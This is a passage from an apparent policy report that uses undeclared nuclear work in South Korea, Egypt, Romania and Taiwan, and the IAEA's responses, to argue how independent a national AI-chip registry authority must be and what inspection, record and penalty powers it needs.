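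The government's earlier conduct is harder to interpret. The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples until it had submitted its declaration. Throughout, it maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material.

This could mean that somebody in the government knew, or that the ministry was repeating what KAERI had told it. In Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, a diplomatic source in Vienna said there were serious questions about the claim of ignorance. Kang and his co-authors lean toward the second explanation and find no sign that senior policymakers supported the enrichment work. They think the ministry did not know about the plutonium until 2003 either, although rumors had circulated among American intelligence officials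 since the early 1980s.

Even on the more charitable reading, the ministry was not diligent enough. The IAEA had raised the plutonium traces with South Korea in 1999 and had twice asked to visit one laser laboratory, so the ministry had good reason to send its own inspectors to find out what was happening there.

### Inspectors on the laboratory's payroll

The inspectors South Korea could have sent worked for KAERI. The country set up its Technology Center for Nuclear Control in 1994 as a division of KAERI, and the center began national inspections in 1997. When KAERI's president approved the laser experiments, the national inspectorate was part of his institute. Min (2006), an official of the center's successor, called this an "independency issue" in the presentation *Introduction to Korean SSAC and Application of RMS for IAEA Safeguards*.

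The center was active and competent. Cameras and electronic seals monitored the fuel at South Korea's 16 light-water power reactors, and the data went to Vienna through a hub at the center. Min estimates that this saved the IAEA 50 to 60 days of inspectors' work a year. The power plants held nearly all of the country's nuclear material and were closely monitored, while a few kilograms of uranium metal were moved around the laboratory that housed the center's offices.

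The government changed the arrangement within weeks of the disclosure. In September 2004 it announced four principles for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, including transparency. In October it replaced the center with a National Nuclear Management and Control Agency. *Korean Efforts in Nonproliferation* (Yoon, 2006) places the new agency at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which made it separate from KAERI but still part of another body. A revised Atomic Energy Act then provided for a larger, separate organization, which opened in 2006 as the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC). The government also planned regular compulsory safeguards training for researchers. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reports ElBaradei's recollection that South Korea was embarrassed enough to fire staff.

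KINAC dates the IAEA's broader conclusion for South Korea to 2008, less than four years after the disclosure. By then the IAEA had spent several years inspecting South Korea under the additional protocol and no longer had to rely on the new institute alone. The conclusion does not prove that the institute would catch another secret experiment.

### What went wrong in South Korea

A national authority can miss undeclared work because nobody is legally required to report it, because the authority cannot enter the building, because it depends on the people it inspects, or because somebody does not want the work reported.

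The South Korean state clearly had to declare this work. Its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1975, and the IAEA found that the agreement required reports on the uranium in the laser experiments and on the metal production, as well as design information for the facilities. Individual scientists may have understood these requirements less well, which would explain the compulsory training. But ignorance of the rules does not easily explain why a dissolved fuel assembly was recorded as an unirradiated discard.

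Access was a problem for the IAEA because, before the additional protocol took effect, it could only request the visits to the laser center as a transparency measure, which South Korea was free to refuse. Access does not explain why the national inspectors missed the work. They belonged to the same institute, and there is no indication that they tried and failed to enter the laser center.

The evidence points to a lack of independence in the case of the 2000 experiments, because an inspector who reported them would have been reporting the head of his own institute. But the center did not exist in 1982, so its position inside KAERI cannot explain the plutonium experiment. KINAC dates the national system itself to 1997, 22 years after South Korea's safeguards agreement took effect. The reactor's entries show that someone was sending accounting reports to the IAEA before then, but apparently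 no national inspector checked them.

KAERI was also unwilling to report, at least about its laser work. It is still unclear whether the government was unwilling too. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, sees no grounds for concluding that South Korea had a policy of concealment, but he writes that some of its early actions could be interpreted as attempts to conceal past failures. The public evidence probably doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

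An independent inspectorate might well have missed the laser experiments too, because the uranium metal was never entered in the accounting records. To detect the experiments, inspectors would have had to visit a laser laboratory that held no declared nuclear material and ask what the scientists were evaporating.

### Egypt: published but not declared

The Egyptian case began in 2004, when the IAEA came across open-source documents that pointed to unreported nuclear material, activities and facilities. Much of the research had appeared in scientific publications, including those of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority, which was also the national safeguards authority responsible for telling the IAEA about such work.

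ElBaradei reported to the Board in February 2005. Goldschmidt's article reproduces his findings, which cover more than two decades. Egypt had failed to report:

- 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used to make uranium metal), 3 kilograms of uranium metal and 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds
- unused fuel rods with uranium enriched to 10 percent, some of which scientists had dissolved in undeclared experiments
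- small amounts of uranium and thorium that scientists irradiated between 1990 and 2003 and then dissolved in three laboratories
- uranium solution and scrap fuel pellets that staff used to test a new plant, the Hydrometallurgy Pilot Plant
- early design information for that plant and for a facility making radioactive isotopes, and changes to the design of two reactors

The main site was the nuclear research center at Inshas, northeast of Cairo. Egypt said the experiments with the enriched fuel rods took place before its safeguards agreement came into force. That would excuse the experiments, but not leaving the remaining rods out of its first inventory.

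Arms Control Today reported that ElBaradei had found no indication of a weapons program, that Egypt's account was consistent with the IAEA's findings so far, and that Egypt had either stopped the activities or placed them under IAEA monitoring. Some of the activities were still sensitive, because dissolving irradiated uranium is an early step in extracting plutonium, and irradiating thorium produces uranium-233, which can sustain a chain reaction.

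Egypt said it had been unclear about its obligations, particularly for small quantities of material used in research. Goldschmidt calls this a weak excuse. It might have been believable for an old jar of thorium powder, but the irradiation experiments continued until about the time the IAEA began to investigate.

### An authority without authority

In 2004, Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority also told the IAEA that it lacked the legal authority to control all the nuclear material and activities in the country. This explanation did not appear in ElBaradei's report or in Egypt's press statement of January 2005. The IAEA's member states learned of the admission about five years later from the agency's confidential safeguards report for 2008, which *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) quotes and criticizes.

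Later events support this explanation. A presidential decree strengthened the authority's powers in 2006, according to *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*, a Reuters story published by Al Arabiya. The authority then searched the whole country and found more unreported material, including items made of depleted uranium. It had presumably missed these earlier because they were in places it had no right to search. Evidence like this, from the same authority before and after it gained more power, is rare in the history of safeguards.

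Samples taken at Inshas in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that the particles had arrived on contaminated containers used to transport radioactive isotopes. By May 2009, the IAEA had not confirmed the source, but it had no indication that Egypt's explanation was wrong. When news of the particles leaked, the Egyptian foreign ministry told AFP (2009) that reports of an investigation were "erroneous and old".

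The authority's weak legal position does not explain everything it missed. It ran the research center at Inshas, so it almost certainly did not need a presidential decree to enter the chemistry building there. The lapses at Inshas more likely happened because nobody outside the authority checked what its scientists used. The authority had to inspect, account for and report on its own research, and its accountants either did not know what their colleagues were publishing or did not think it mattered.

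The four possible causes therefore differ in importance between Egypt and South Korea. Egypt as a state had a legal duty to report, but the authority may have had no power to make other holders of material report to it. The authority had problems with access outside Inshas and with independence inside it. The case for a lack of will is weak, because scientists who want to hide an experiment do not usually publish it. Goldschmidt agrees that there were no grounds for alleging deliberate evasion. But he objects to treating publication as an excuse, because any state with a secret program could then publish something in an obscure journal and call its failure to report an oversight.

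Egypt separated the regulator from the researchers later than South Korea did. A March 2010 law created the Egyptian Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Authority, which has its own budget and reports to the prime minister, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report*. The law also covers safeguards.

### Was the Board too lenient?

On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed that South Korea's failure to report was "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities "have not been significant", that there was no indication the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated (IAEA, 2004). The Board passed no resolution and made no formal finding that South Korea had broken its agreement. It treated Egypt the same way the following year, and ElBaradei used milder language, calling the Egyptian failures "a matter of concern".

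The IAEA's Board did not find either South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, a finding that would have required it under the agency's statute to report them to the UN Security Council. Goldschmidt argues that both countries were plainly in non-compliance and that the Board avoided saying so partly for political reasons. It had not yet made such a finding about Iran, whose violations were much worse. South Korea was also taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear program, where a referral would have embarrassed it. With Egypt, the Board probably had the South Korean precedent in mind and did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

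Goldschmidt also rejected the argument that the quantities were too small to matter. Iran had used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas to test its centrifuges in secret, and the Board did not consider that trivial. He proposed that the Board go back and find both countries in non-compliance, then report them to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Libya in 2004. Libya suffered no penalty, and its relations with the United States improved.

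Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) is blunter, calling the outcome "a free pass" for South Korea. It alleges that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report, though the report describes it in detail. The article also quotes David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, who thought that material so close to bomb grade showed that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons".

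Many South Koreans thought the outside world had overreacted. In *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, a study from a government-funded institute in Seoul, Cheon accepts that the failures were serious. But he complains about leaks of a confidential declaration and about an American newspaper that called the scientists "rogue". Cheon asks whether the newspaper would have used that word for Japanese scientists after a 206-kilogram discrepancy in Japan's plutonium accounts emerged in 2003. A discrepancy in declared accounts differs from an undeclared experiment, but the complaint about unequal treatment is easy to understand.

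Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, is less troubled by the Board's discretion because he thinks no definition of non-compliance will settle the marginal cases and the Board needs room to respond to each one. Goldschmidt has the better legal argument, since both countries failed for years to report material that their agreements covered. The practical results give Findlay more support. Both governments strengthened their national authorities without a referral, and South Korea did so very quickly. The IAEA's silence about the Egyptian authority's lack of power is harder to defend, because other governments could not press Egypt to fix a problem that nobody had told them about.

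### Research clusters and the registry

The national authorities missed work at laboratories that belonged to the state. A compute registry could easily do the same. Its designers worry about smugglers, cloud companies and military sites, and may trust a public research institute because it is part of the government. Such an institute might even seem the obvious choice to run the registry, because it employs people who understand AI chips.

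The United States would face this choice early. The Department of Energy owns national laboratories that run some of the world's largest research supercomputers, and its NNSA already manages the American nuclear database. If the government followed that precedent for chips, the department would keep the accounts of its own laboratories. It could still run the chip database, but someone outside the department would have to count the laboratories' chips.

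Suppose a National AI Institute registers 2,000 chips and also houses the registry authority. Its director approves a project that uses another 400 unregistered chips, which the institute salvaged from old servers and from stock it had written off as broken. The registry staff, who work for the director, would find the 2,000 chips in place at every count and would have little reason to inspect a hall where the registry lists no chips.

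If the institute instead reports to an outside authority, the 400 chips could still stay hidden for a while, as KAERI's uranium metal might have. But the outside inspectors would lose nothing by reporting the director. They would also need the right to enter rooms with no registered chips, the equivalent of where the Korean lasers were, and they should examine written-off chips before the institute removes them from its records. The law would have to give them these powers over every public body that buys chips, including universities and other ministries. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as the Egyptian authority before 2006.

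They should also read the institute's papers, since AI researchers often publish the type and number of chips they used to train a model. If the institute registered 2,000 chips and published a paper about a training run on 2,400, the authority would have reason to ask about the other 400. There might be an innocent explanation, such as that the researchers rented them from a cloud company, whose records would show it.

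A compute registry could exempt small research machines more safely than the IAEA could ignore small nuclear experiments, provided that the exemption depends on the number of chips and not on whether the owner calls the work research. A laboratory that enriches 200 milligrams of uranium learns something about enrichment that it could use on a larger scale, which is why the Board took the nature of the work more seriously than the amount. Researchers who use eight unregistered chips learn nothing that they could not learn on eight registered ones.

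## What undeclared nuclear work took place in Romania and Taiwan?

Romania separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and a later government reported it. Taiwan worked for about two decades toward the ability to build a bomb, and the United States stepped in to stop it in the 1970s and again in 1988. In South Korea and Egypt, the national authorities were too weak or too close to the laboratories to catch their own scientists, but the people behind the work in Romania and Taiwan may have been the political leaders the authorities answered to. If so, a stronger authority might have changed little.

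### Romania reports itself

On 29 April 1992 Romania sent the IAEA a special report and asked for a special inspection, one outside the routine schedule. The government had discovered that scientists under the former regime had done undeclared laboratory research on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1992) reproduces a letter in which Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, said the inspectors had confirmed that the experiments took place in December 1985 and yielded about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms, about 80,000 times that amount, as roughly enough for a bomb. Blix told the Board of Governors on 17 June that Romania should have reported the work under its safeguards agreement.

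The Board took note of the non-compliance, declared itself satisfied that Romania had corrected it, and thanked the new government for reporting it. The Board also reported the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly "for information purposes", as the IAEA's statute required. Blix sent his letter on 2 July, nine weeks after Romania's report.

Goldschmidt later wanted the Board to treat South Korea and Egypt in the same way. The Romanian case supports his argument. The Board had once reported a country over a tenth of a gram, so it is hard to see how South Korea's quantities could have been too small to report. Romania was the easier case politically, though, because its government had asked for the inspection itself and was accusing a regime that had fallen.

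Blix did not say who had ordered the experiments or why. Later accounts describe a secret nuclear weapons program under Ceaușescu. Separating 100 milligrams of plutonium would fit either the early stages of such a program or a small research project.

Romania's nuclear accounts seem to have played no part in the discovery. More than six years passed between the experiments and the special report, and Blix credited the report to the government's own initiative. The change of government removed the motive for hiding the work, since the new leaders lost nothing by exposing their predecessors and had some trust to gain. They still took more than two years after Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989 to report it.

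### Inspecting a place that is not a member

The IAEA inspects Taiwan, although Taiwan is not a member and most governments do not recognize it as a state. *Taiwan's spent nuclear fuel* (Pacific Forum, 2024) describes two safeguards agreements, a bilateral one with the United States and a trilateral one with the United States and the IAEA. The United States also claimed "fallback" rights, which would let it apply safeguards if the IAEA's arrangements failed. In Pacific Forum's view, the United States has more leverage over Taiwan's nuclear program than over any other foreign one.

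Taiwan's position under the NPT is unusual. A local defense analyst told the Taipei Times (2004) that Taiwan was not a party to the treaty. But *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a December 1978 plan for Taiwan to give a confidential assurance that it considered itself bound by the treaty.

The trilateral agreement works from an inventory of safeguarded items. This is a weaker starting point than a comprehensive agreement, which also covers unlisted material. In 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan place all its present and future nuclear facilities and materials under their bilateral agreement, presumably because some were still outside it. When West German companies wanted to supply Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, American officials decided that both the United States and Taiwan would have to approve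 adding the German equipment to the trilateral inventory.

American conditions on exported chips have the same limitation. If a country buys 10,000 American chips and 2,000 Chinese ones, the conditions cover only the American chips.

An international agreement on chips would be badly incomplete without Taiwan, the home of TSMC, but China would hardly accept Taiwan as a party. The trilateral agreement is a useful precedent because it allows an international body to inspect Taiwan without anyone having to decide whether Taiwan is a state. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a book by Albright and his colleague Andrea Stricker, reports that China and the United States shared some information about Taiwan's nuclear activities.

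### A reactor and a hot laboratory

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, and Taiwan's military soon drew up plans for its own weapons program. FAS's *Taiwan* describes planned purchases that included a reactor, a plant to make heavy water for it, and a plant to separate plutonium. In 1967 Wu Ta-you, a physicist and science adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, persuaded Chiang to reject the Defense Ministry's proposal, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

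Historians disagree about how much Chiang himself pushed for the program. The Taipei Times (1999) cites a historian who told the American embassy in 1966 that Chiang was its driving force. Chiang turned down a particular plan the following year, but that doesn't show he had given up on the program's aim.

Taiwan built much of what the military wanted anyway, through a nominally civilian program. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) shared a site and a security perimeter with the military's Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology. Canada supplied INER's main reactor, the Taiwan Research Reactor, and construction began in September 1969. The reactor was the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the Taiwanese reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

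That plutonium would be inside used fuel, and Taiwan would need a reprocessing plant to extract it. INER had a shielded "hot laboratory" for radioactive work, but estimates of its capacity differ widely. According to a State Department telegram, a Taiwanese official described a planned reprocessing laboratory that would produce 300 grams a year. The Taipei Times later reported that an official claimed the hot laboratory could make only about 15 grams. Accumulating 8 kilograms would take almost 27 years at the higher rate and more than 500 years at the lower one.

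By either figure, the laboratory was more useful for learning the chemistry than for producing bombs. American officials worried more about a larger plant, and in October 1973 they learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about buying one. The foreign minister told them the following month that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea, but by the summer of 1976 American embassies were again reporting negotiations.

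### What the inspectors found

That summer Rudolph Rometsch, the head of IAEA safeguards, inspected the reactor and the buildings around it, and what he found made him suspect secret reprocessing work. A Washington Post reporter interviewed him. When American diplomats asked about the interview, Rometsch said he had told the reporter only that reprocessing could eventually take place, not that it was under way. Ten days later the newspaper ran its story under the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel".

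The United States protested in September. Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave the American ambassador his personal assurance. Within four months, American officials learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology.

A team of American experts visited in January 1977 and told INER's leaders that Washington had become stricter about some kinds of research. According to the cable home, their hosts "sat in deep silence for several minutes." Soon afterwards an official, probably an IAEA inspector, reported that the reactor's spent fuel pond had an exit port that safeguards did not cover.

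Taiwan had declared the fuel, so an inspector could count the rods in the pond and compare the total with the declared number. But because an exit was unwatched, she could not know where a rod had been since her last visit, or whether someone had replaced it with a dummy.

Whether Taiwan removed any fuel is still disputed. According to Burr, inspectors had found no diversion by March 1977 but had uncovered deceptive practices that suggested one was possible. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) makes the stronger claim that inspectors detected attempts to use spent fuel outside the reactor in violation of safeguards. Burr's account relies on a cable from the time of the discovery, but officials censored parts of the cable before releasing it, and it does not cover what inspectors learned later.

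At the end of March, without waiting for proof, the United States demanded that Taiwan suspend operation of the reactor, end work that could lead to weapons material, hand over its plutonium and redirect INER's research toward electricity. Chiang agreed in April. Taiwan closed the hot laboratory and shut down the reactor, telling most of INER's staff that the shutdown was for routine maintenance. The IAEA put more cameras at the reactor, examined its used fuel and began to inspect all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, because Taiwan had volunteered so little about its work with plutonium.

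The accounts therefore helped expose Taiwan's work in the 1970s. IAEA inspectors went to the site because the reactor there was declared, and they saw things that were not. As far as the published record shows, no discrepancy in the accounts revealed the work. American embassies and intelligence agencies supplied the evidence about foreign purchases, which no fuel ledger would have contained.

In 1978 another American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment program at the Chungshan Institute. The concern was partly about research on laser enrichment, which South Korean scientists would use 22 years later. The United States asked Taiwan to stop, and Chiang, by now president, replied that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing a nuclear weapon. A State Department briefing that September reported no evidence of a weapons program but recommended watching some of INER's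 research closely.

### The colonel who left

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, was also an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By his account in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, the agency contacted him in 1982 and gave him a polygraph test. He then met its officers every two or three months near a night market in Taipei, and they talked mostly about what the government was buying for its nuclear research. Many people had believed he was already an American spy in the 1970s, but Albright and Stricker conclude that he was not, so the earlier intelligence probably came from somebody else.

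In 1985, General Hau Pei-tsun, Taiwan's chief of the general staff, reportedly ordered the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. The military thought Taiwan could hold out no longer than that against a Chinese attack. Taiwan was also building a secret plant to separate plutonium from the research reactor's fuel.

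In January 1988, while Chang and his family were on vacation, the CIA secretly took them to the United States. President Chiang died the same month. Albright and Stricker argue that the timing was deliberate, because the Reagan administration feared that Hau would use the president's death to seize power and order a bomb built.

American officials then went to INER, where, according to Burr, they found a hot cell facility that had not yet separated any plutonium. Albright and Stricker describe a larger plant, which Taiwan had to fill with concrete, using 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete production for the day. By March Taiwan had stopped building the plant and shut down the reactor, according to a New York Times story relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The United States also insisted that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another promise to give up nuclear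 weapons research.

Even if every ledger in Taiwan was correct, the accounts were unlikely to reveal the new plant, because it would hold no nuclear material until somebody brought in used fuel. The closest equivalent for chips is an empty hall with power and cooling for 20,000 chips, which would not appear in a chip registry. A registry of data centers, of the kind Scher and Thiergart considered, would at least give inspectors a reason to ask what the hall was for.

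Taiwan had also kept the reactor that was its main source of plutonium through ten years of inspections and promises. It had agreed with the United States in the late 1970s to convert the reactor to a less risky fuel, and the two governments planned to remove the used fuel. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists American cables from late 1987 about both projects, including one about delays in moving the fuel.

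### Did Taiwan want a bomb?

*How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a CNN feature by Cheung, describes a government racing to build its first bomb. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) reports instead that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a weapon within a few months but had no specific intention of building one. American intelligence similarly judged in 1972 that Taiwan meant to develop the capability but doubted that it would decide to test or stockpile weapons.

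Hau's published diary is ambiguous. The Taipei Times (2000) quotes him as saying that researchers at the Chungshan Institute simulated explosions on a computer and never tested a device. He compared Taiwan with Israel, which many people believe has nuclear weapons although nobody has reported an Israeli test.

The more limited reading fits the evidence better, because an order to be ready within three to six months makes sense only if Taiwan had not yet decided to build. The work was still not innocent, since a separation plant is most of the way to a bomb, and Taiwan had promised not to build one.

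It is harder to say how senior the people directing the work were. Before the 1980s, American officials thought some of Taiwan's scientists and soldiers might be going further than its political leaders wanted. They tried to strengthen "moderates" such as Victor Cheng, secretary general of Taiwan's atomic energy agency. If the officials were right, a civilian authority with the power to enter INER and the Chungshan Institute could have helped the leaders keep their promises. But the American ambassador thought in 1977 that the government itself had apparently decided to acquire the capability, and in 1985 the order came from the head of the armed forces, whom a civilian authority would have had trouble stopping under martial law.

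### Samples without an explanation

Taiwan signed an additional protocol in 1998, and IAEA inspectors took environmental samples there. In October 2004 the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed diplomats, that the samples suggested Taiwan had conducted plutonium separation experiments until about 20 years earlier. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council told the Taipei Times that the report was misleading. Its vice chairman said that scientists had studied plutonium as a possible fuel for power plants but had not separated any for weapons, and that the work had ended in the late 1970s.

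A few weeks later, one of the council's directors was less certain in private. *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as the American embassy, records a meeting in Seattle. The director said that INER could not satisfactorily explain samples suggesting nuclear activity in the 1980s, and that some of the people who knew what had happened were dead. The American side offered to help by searching its own files from the past 30 years.

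By then Taiwan was a democracy, and its officials seem to have tried to answer the IAEA's questions. They could not do what Romania had done because they lacked either the records or the witnesses. A willing successor government can correct a false declaration only if it can find out what its predecessors did.

### What a better registry could prevent

Whether a national registry can prevent a violation depends mainly on who wants the chips left out.

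| Who leaves chips out | What a strong registry authority can do | What outsiders may still need |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who misunderstands the rules | Count the chips and correct the entries | Little beyond routine checks |
| A laboratory director acting alone | Enter the laboratory and report the director | Evidence that the authority acted |
| A military faction acting against the leaders' wishes | Tell the leaders, if it can enter military sites | Sales records and intelligence on purchases |
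| The head of government | Very little, since the leader can replace its staff | An insider, a successor or foreign intelligence |

In the last row, the registry can still help outsiders prove what happened. Suppose a president orders a state cloud company to give 3,000 registered chips to a secret military project. The company reports them as broken. The head of the registry authority asks to see the scrap and loses his job. The project buys another 1,000 chips from smugglers.

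Two years later an engineer leaves the country with photographs of 40 running servers, each with eight chips, and a list of the chips' 320 serial numbers. The international body finds 240 of the numbers among the chips the government reported as broken and no entry for the other 80. The manufacturer confirms that it made all 320 chips and names the first buyers.

With the registry, the engineer has 320 claims that inspectors can check against what the government itself declared. Without it, she would have only her account of some computers, and the government could say that they were ordinary machines or that the photographs came from somewhere else. Someone could still have forged the labels, so inspectors would want to test the chips themselves. The government could refuse to let them in, but it would then have to explain how she got the serial numbers of 240 chips that it had reported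 as scrap.

For this to work, the international body would need a copy of the full list of serial numbers at each reporting date that the government could not change afterwards. This copy would also help a successor government trace when chips left the accounts and who signed the entries, the kind of information INER could not find in 2004.

Chang's case also bears on Harack and colleagues' doubts about whistleblowers. He was a colonel and the deputy director of the institute at the center of the program, the sort of person a state would consider loyal, yet he talked to the CIA for years. According to Albright and Stricker, he did so because he feared the program could start a war with China. But one informant in one program is weak evidence, and the secret programs we know about are the ones that somebody exposed, so a chip treaty could not count on a similar informant in every country.

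Proof also has to reach someone who can act on it. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel, weapons and protection, and it gave up the secret plant within months. Chiang had complained ten years earlier that Washington treated his government "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." A country that imports all its AI chips might be almost as exposed to pressure from its supplier. The United States and China are not in that position. If an engineer brought a list of serial numbers out of either country, other governments could publish it and stop trusting that country's declarations, but they might not be able to shut the project down.

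## How independent must the registry authority be, and what powers does it need?

The IAEA's current criteria would rule out South Korea's old arrangement, in which the national inspectors worked for a laboratory they were supposed to inspect. IAEA experts apply these criteria, set out in the agency's guidelines (IAEA, 2021), when a government asks for a review of its national system. The authority should be "separated legally and administratively" from the bodies that promote nuclear energy or run nuclear plants, have enough money and competent staff, and be able to work "without undue interference".

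The guidelines include questions for the reviewers about how the state guarantees the authority's independence from the plants it oversees, including those run by "State bodies using nuclear energy", and whether the authority's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry. If the industry doubles and the number of inspectors stays the same, oversight weakens even without cuts. With AI chips, this could happen within a couple of years.

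The older legal text, INFCIRC/153, is less demanding than the 2021 guidelines. Under paragraph 81, the IAEA considers "the extent to which the operators of facilities are functionally independent" of the national system when it decides how much to inspect a plant. This seems to concern who does which job, regardless of who owns the plant. A state that owned both the plant and the authority could pass the test if the plant's staff neither kept the state's accounts nor gave orders to the people who did. The 2021 guidelines would also call for two legally separate bodies.

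The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) lists more practical factors, such as who appoints and dismisses the authority's leaders and how companies can appeal its decisions. For countries with nuclear plants, it suggests placing the authority as high as the prime minister's office or parliament. It also describes a less demanding protection at one existing authority, where the director responsible for safeguards can decide those matters without the other directors' approval.

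### Rules and rights of entry

The 2021 guidelines list eight powers for a national authority. Most have an obvious equivalent for data centers, and most would meet resistance there.

An authority must be able to issue binding rules. For a compute registry, these would define which chip models are covered, require the receiving site to scan serial numbers, and set deadlines for reports. The rules should rest on a law, which is harder to undo than the executive order behind the American cluster reports proposed in 2024. But the TPP threshold belongs in regulations, which are usually easier to change, because a legislature that wrote it into the law would have to amend the law every time chips improved. According to the 2018 guide, regulations can also bind people who hold no license, such as researchers who study the nuclear fuel cycle without handling nuclear material. A compute registry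 would need this power over colocation landlords and repair depots like the one where Tarn Data's missing server turned up.

A nuclear authority should also be able to enter any nuclear facility or related establishment "at any time". This is broader access than the IAEA has in routine inspections. The registry authority would need the same right for data halls, chip warehouses and repair depots.

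Many constitutions limit searches of business premises. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had turned them away. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because inspectors can show that they chose the business under a neutral general plan instead of showing that they suspect a violation. Choosing sites at random from the registry would probably meet this standard, and inspectors could get the warrant before they arrived, without alerting the operator.

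The Supreme Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, including gun dealing and mining, from the warrant requirement. Congress could try to bring data centers into this group by licensing them, but the Court has been reluctant to expand it. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels and struck down a city rule that made them show police their guest registers on demand, because owners had no chance to contest the demand first. A cloud company's customer list resembles a guest register, so an American authority would probably need to offer that chance before it could punish a company for withholding its list.

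BIS has also tried to gain access to data centers by consent. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS's 2024 approval program for foreign data centers, which the agency has since abolished, could require operators to agree to on-site reviews and their governments to give assurances. Consent can work well while an operator is waiting for chips, but it is much less useful against a company that already has all the chips it wants or that buys from smugglers.

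### Records and secrets

Under the guidelines, the authority can demand the reports and documents that are "essential" to its inspections. To count chips, it needs delivery notes, serial number scans and repair logs. It doesn't need to know who rents the chips, so the cloud company could withhold customer names until the authority had a specific reason to ask for them.

Operators would still worry about leaks. If a record shows that one AI developer has rented 20,000 chips for three months, a competitor can guess that a large model is on the way. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) discuss a proposed government register of advanced AI models and warn that the amount of computing power behind a model can be commercially sensitive, and that the locations of data centers could help saboteurs and thieves. They would keep most of the register confidential and publish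 only enough for businesses to check that a model is on it. A compute registry could likewise let anyone confirm that a cloud provider is registered without showing how many chips the provider has.

Confidentiality is another reason to want an independent authority. Nuclear inspection has had to deal with trade secrets from early on. INFCIRC/66, an older model agreement excerpted by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), obliges the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". A national authority could put a similar duty on its staff, with criminal penalties for leaks. But a foreign cloud company will not be very reassured by this if the ministry that keeps the registry also owns shares in a domestic competitor.

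### Losses and penalties

Under the guidelines, operators should promptly report any event that might mean nuclear material has been lost. In the United States, an operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as its accounts suggest that material is missing, without waiting for proof, and faces penalties if it does not. Under a similar rule, Tarn Data would have to report its eight missing chips as soon as a count came up short.

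A company may hesitate to do this because, if the eight chips turn up in China, its own notice could become evidence that it broke export law. The authority could offer lower penalties for prompt reports and much higher ones for late reports, but companies would have little reason to rely on that offer unless the prosecutors and the export-control office agreed to it.

A fixed fine is hard to set at the right level. In 2025, 800 H100 chips were worth about $25 million, at about $31,000 each. A smuggler who failed to register them could treat a $1 million fine as a 4 percent tax. The same fine could ruin a university laboratory that forgot to register eight chips. McKernon and colleagues prefer fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, as in European data protection law, where the maximum is 4 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would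 be $400 million.

However, they rely more on the market than on fines, and would require businesses to use only registered models. For chips, the law could forbid suppliers from selling to owners whose registration is overdue. Data centers replace faulty chips all the time and buy new ones every year or two, so such a ban would quickly affect operators. It would not affect the smuggler with 800 chips, because he has no account with any official supplier.

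### Classified sites

An authority also needs the right to share its findings, and it should be able to do so without a minister's approval. The guidelines limit sharing to "authorized organizations", which for a compute registry would include customs, the export-control office and the international body.

Governments will make an exception for defense, as they did in the nuclear system. Under its agreement with the IAEA, Britain accepts safeguards "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (UK government, 2018). The government decides what national security requires, so this limit is less strict than "only" suggests.

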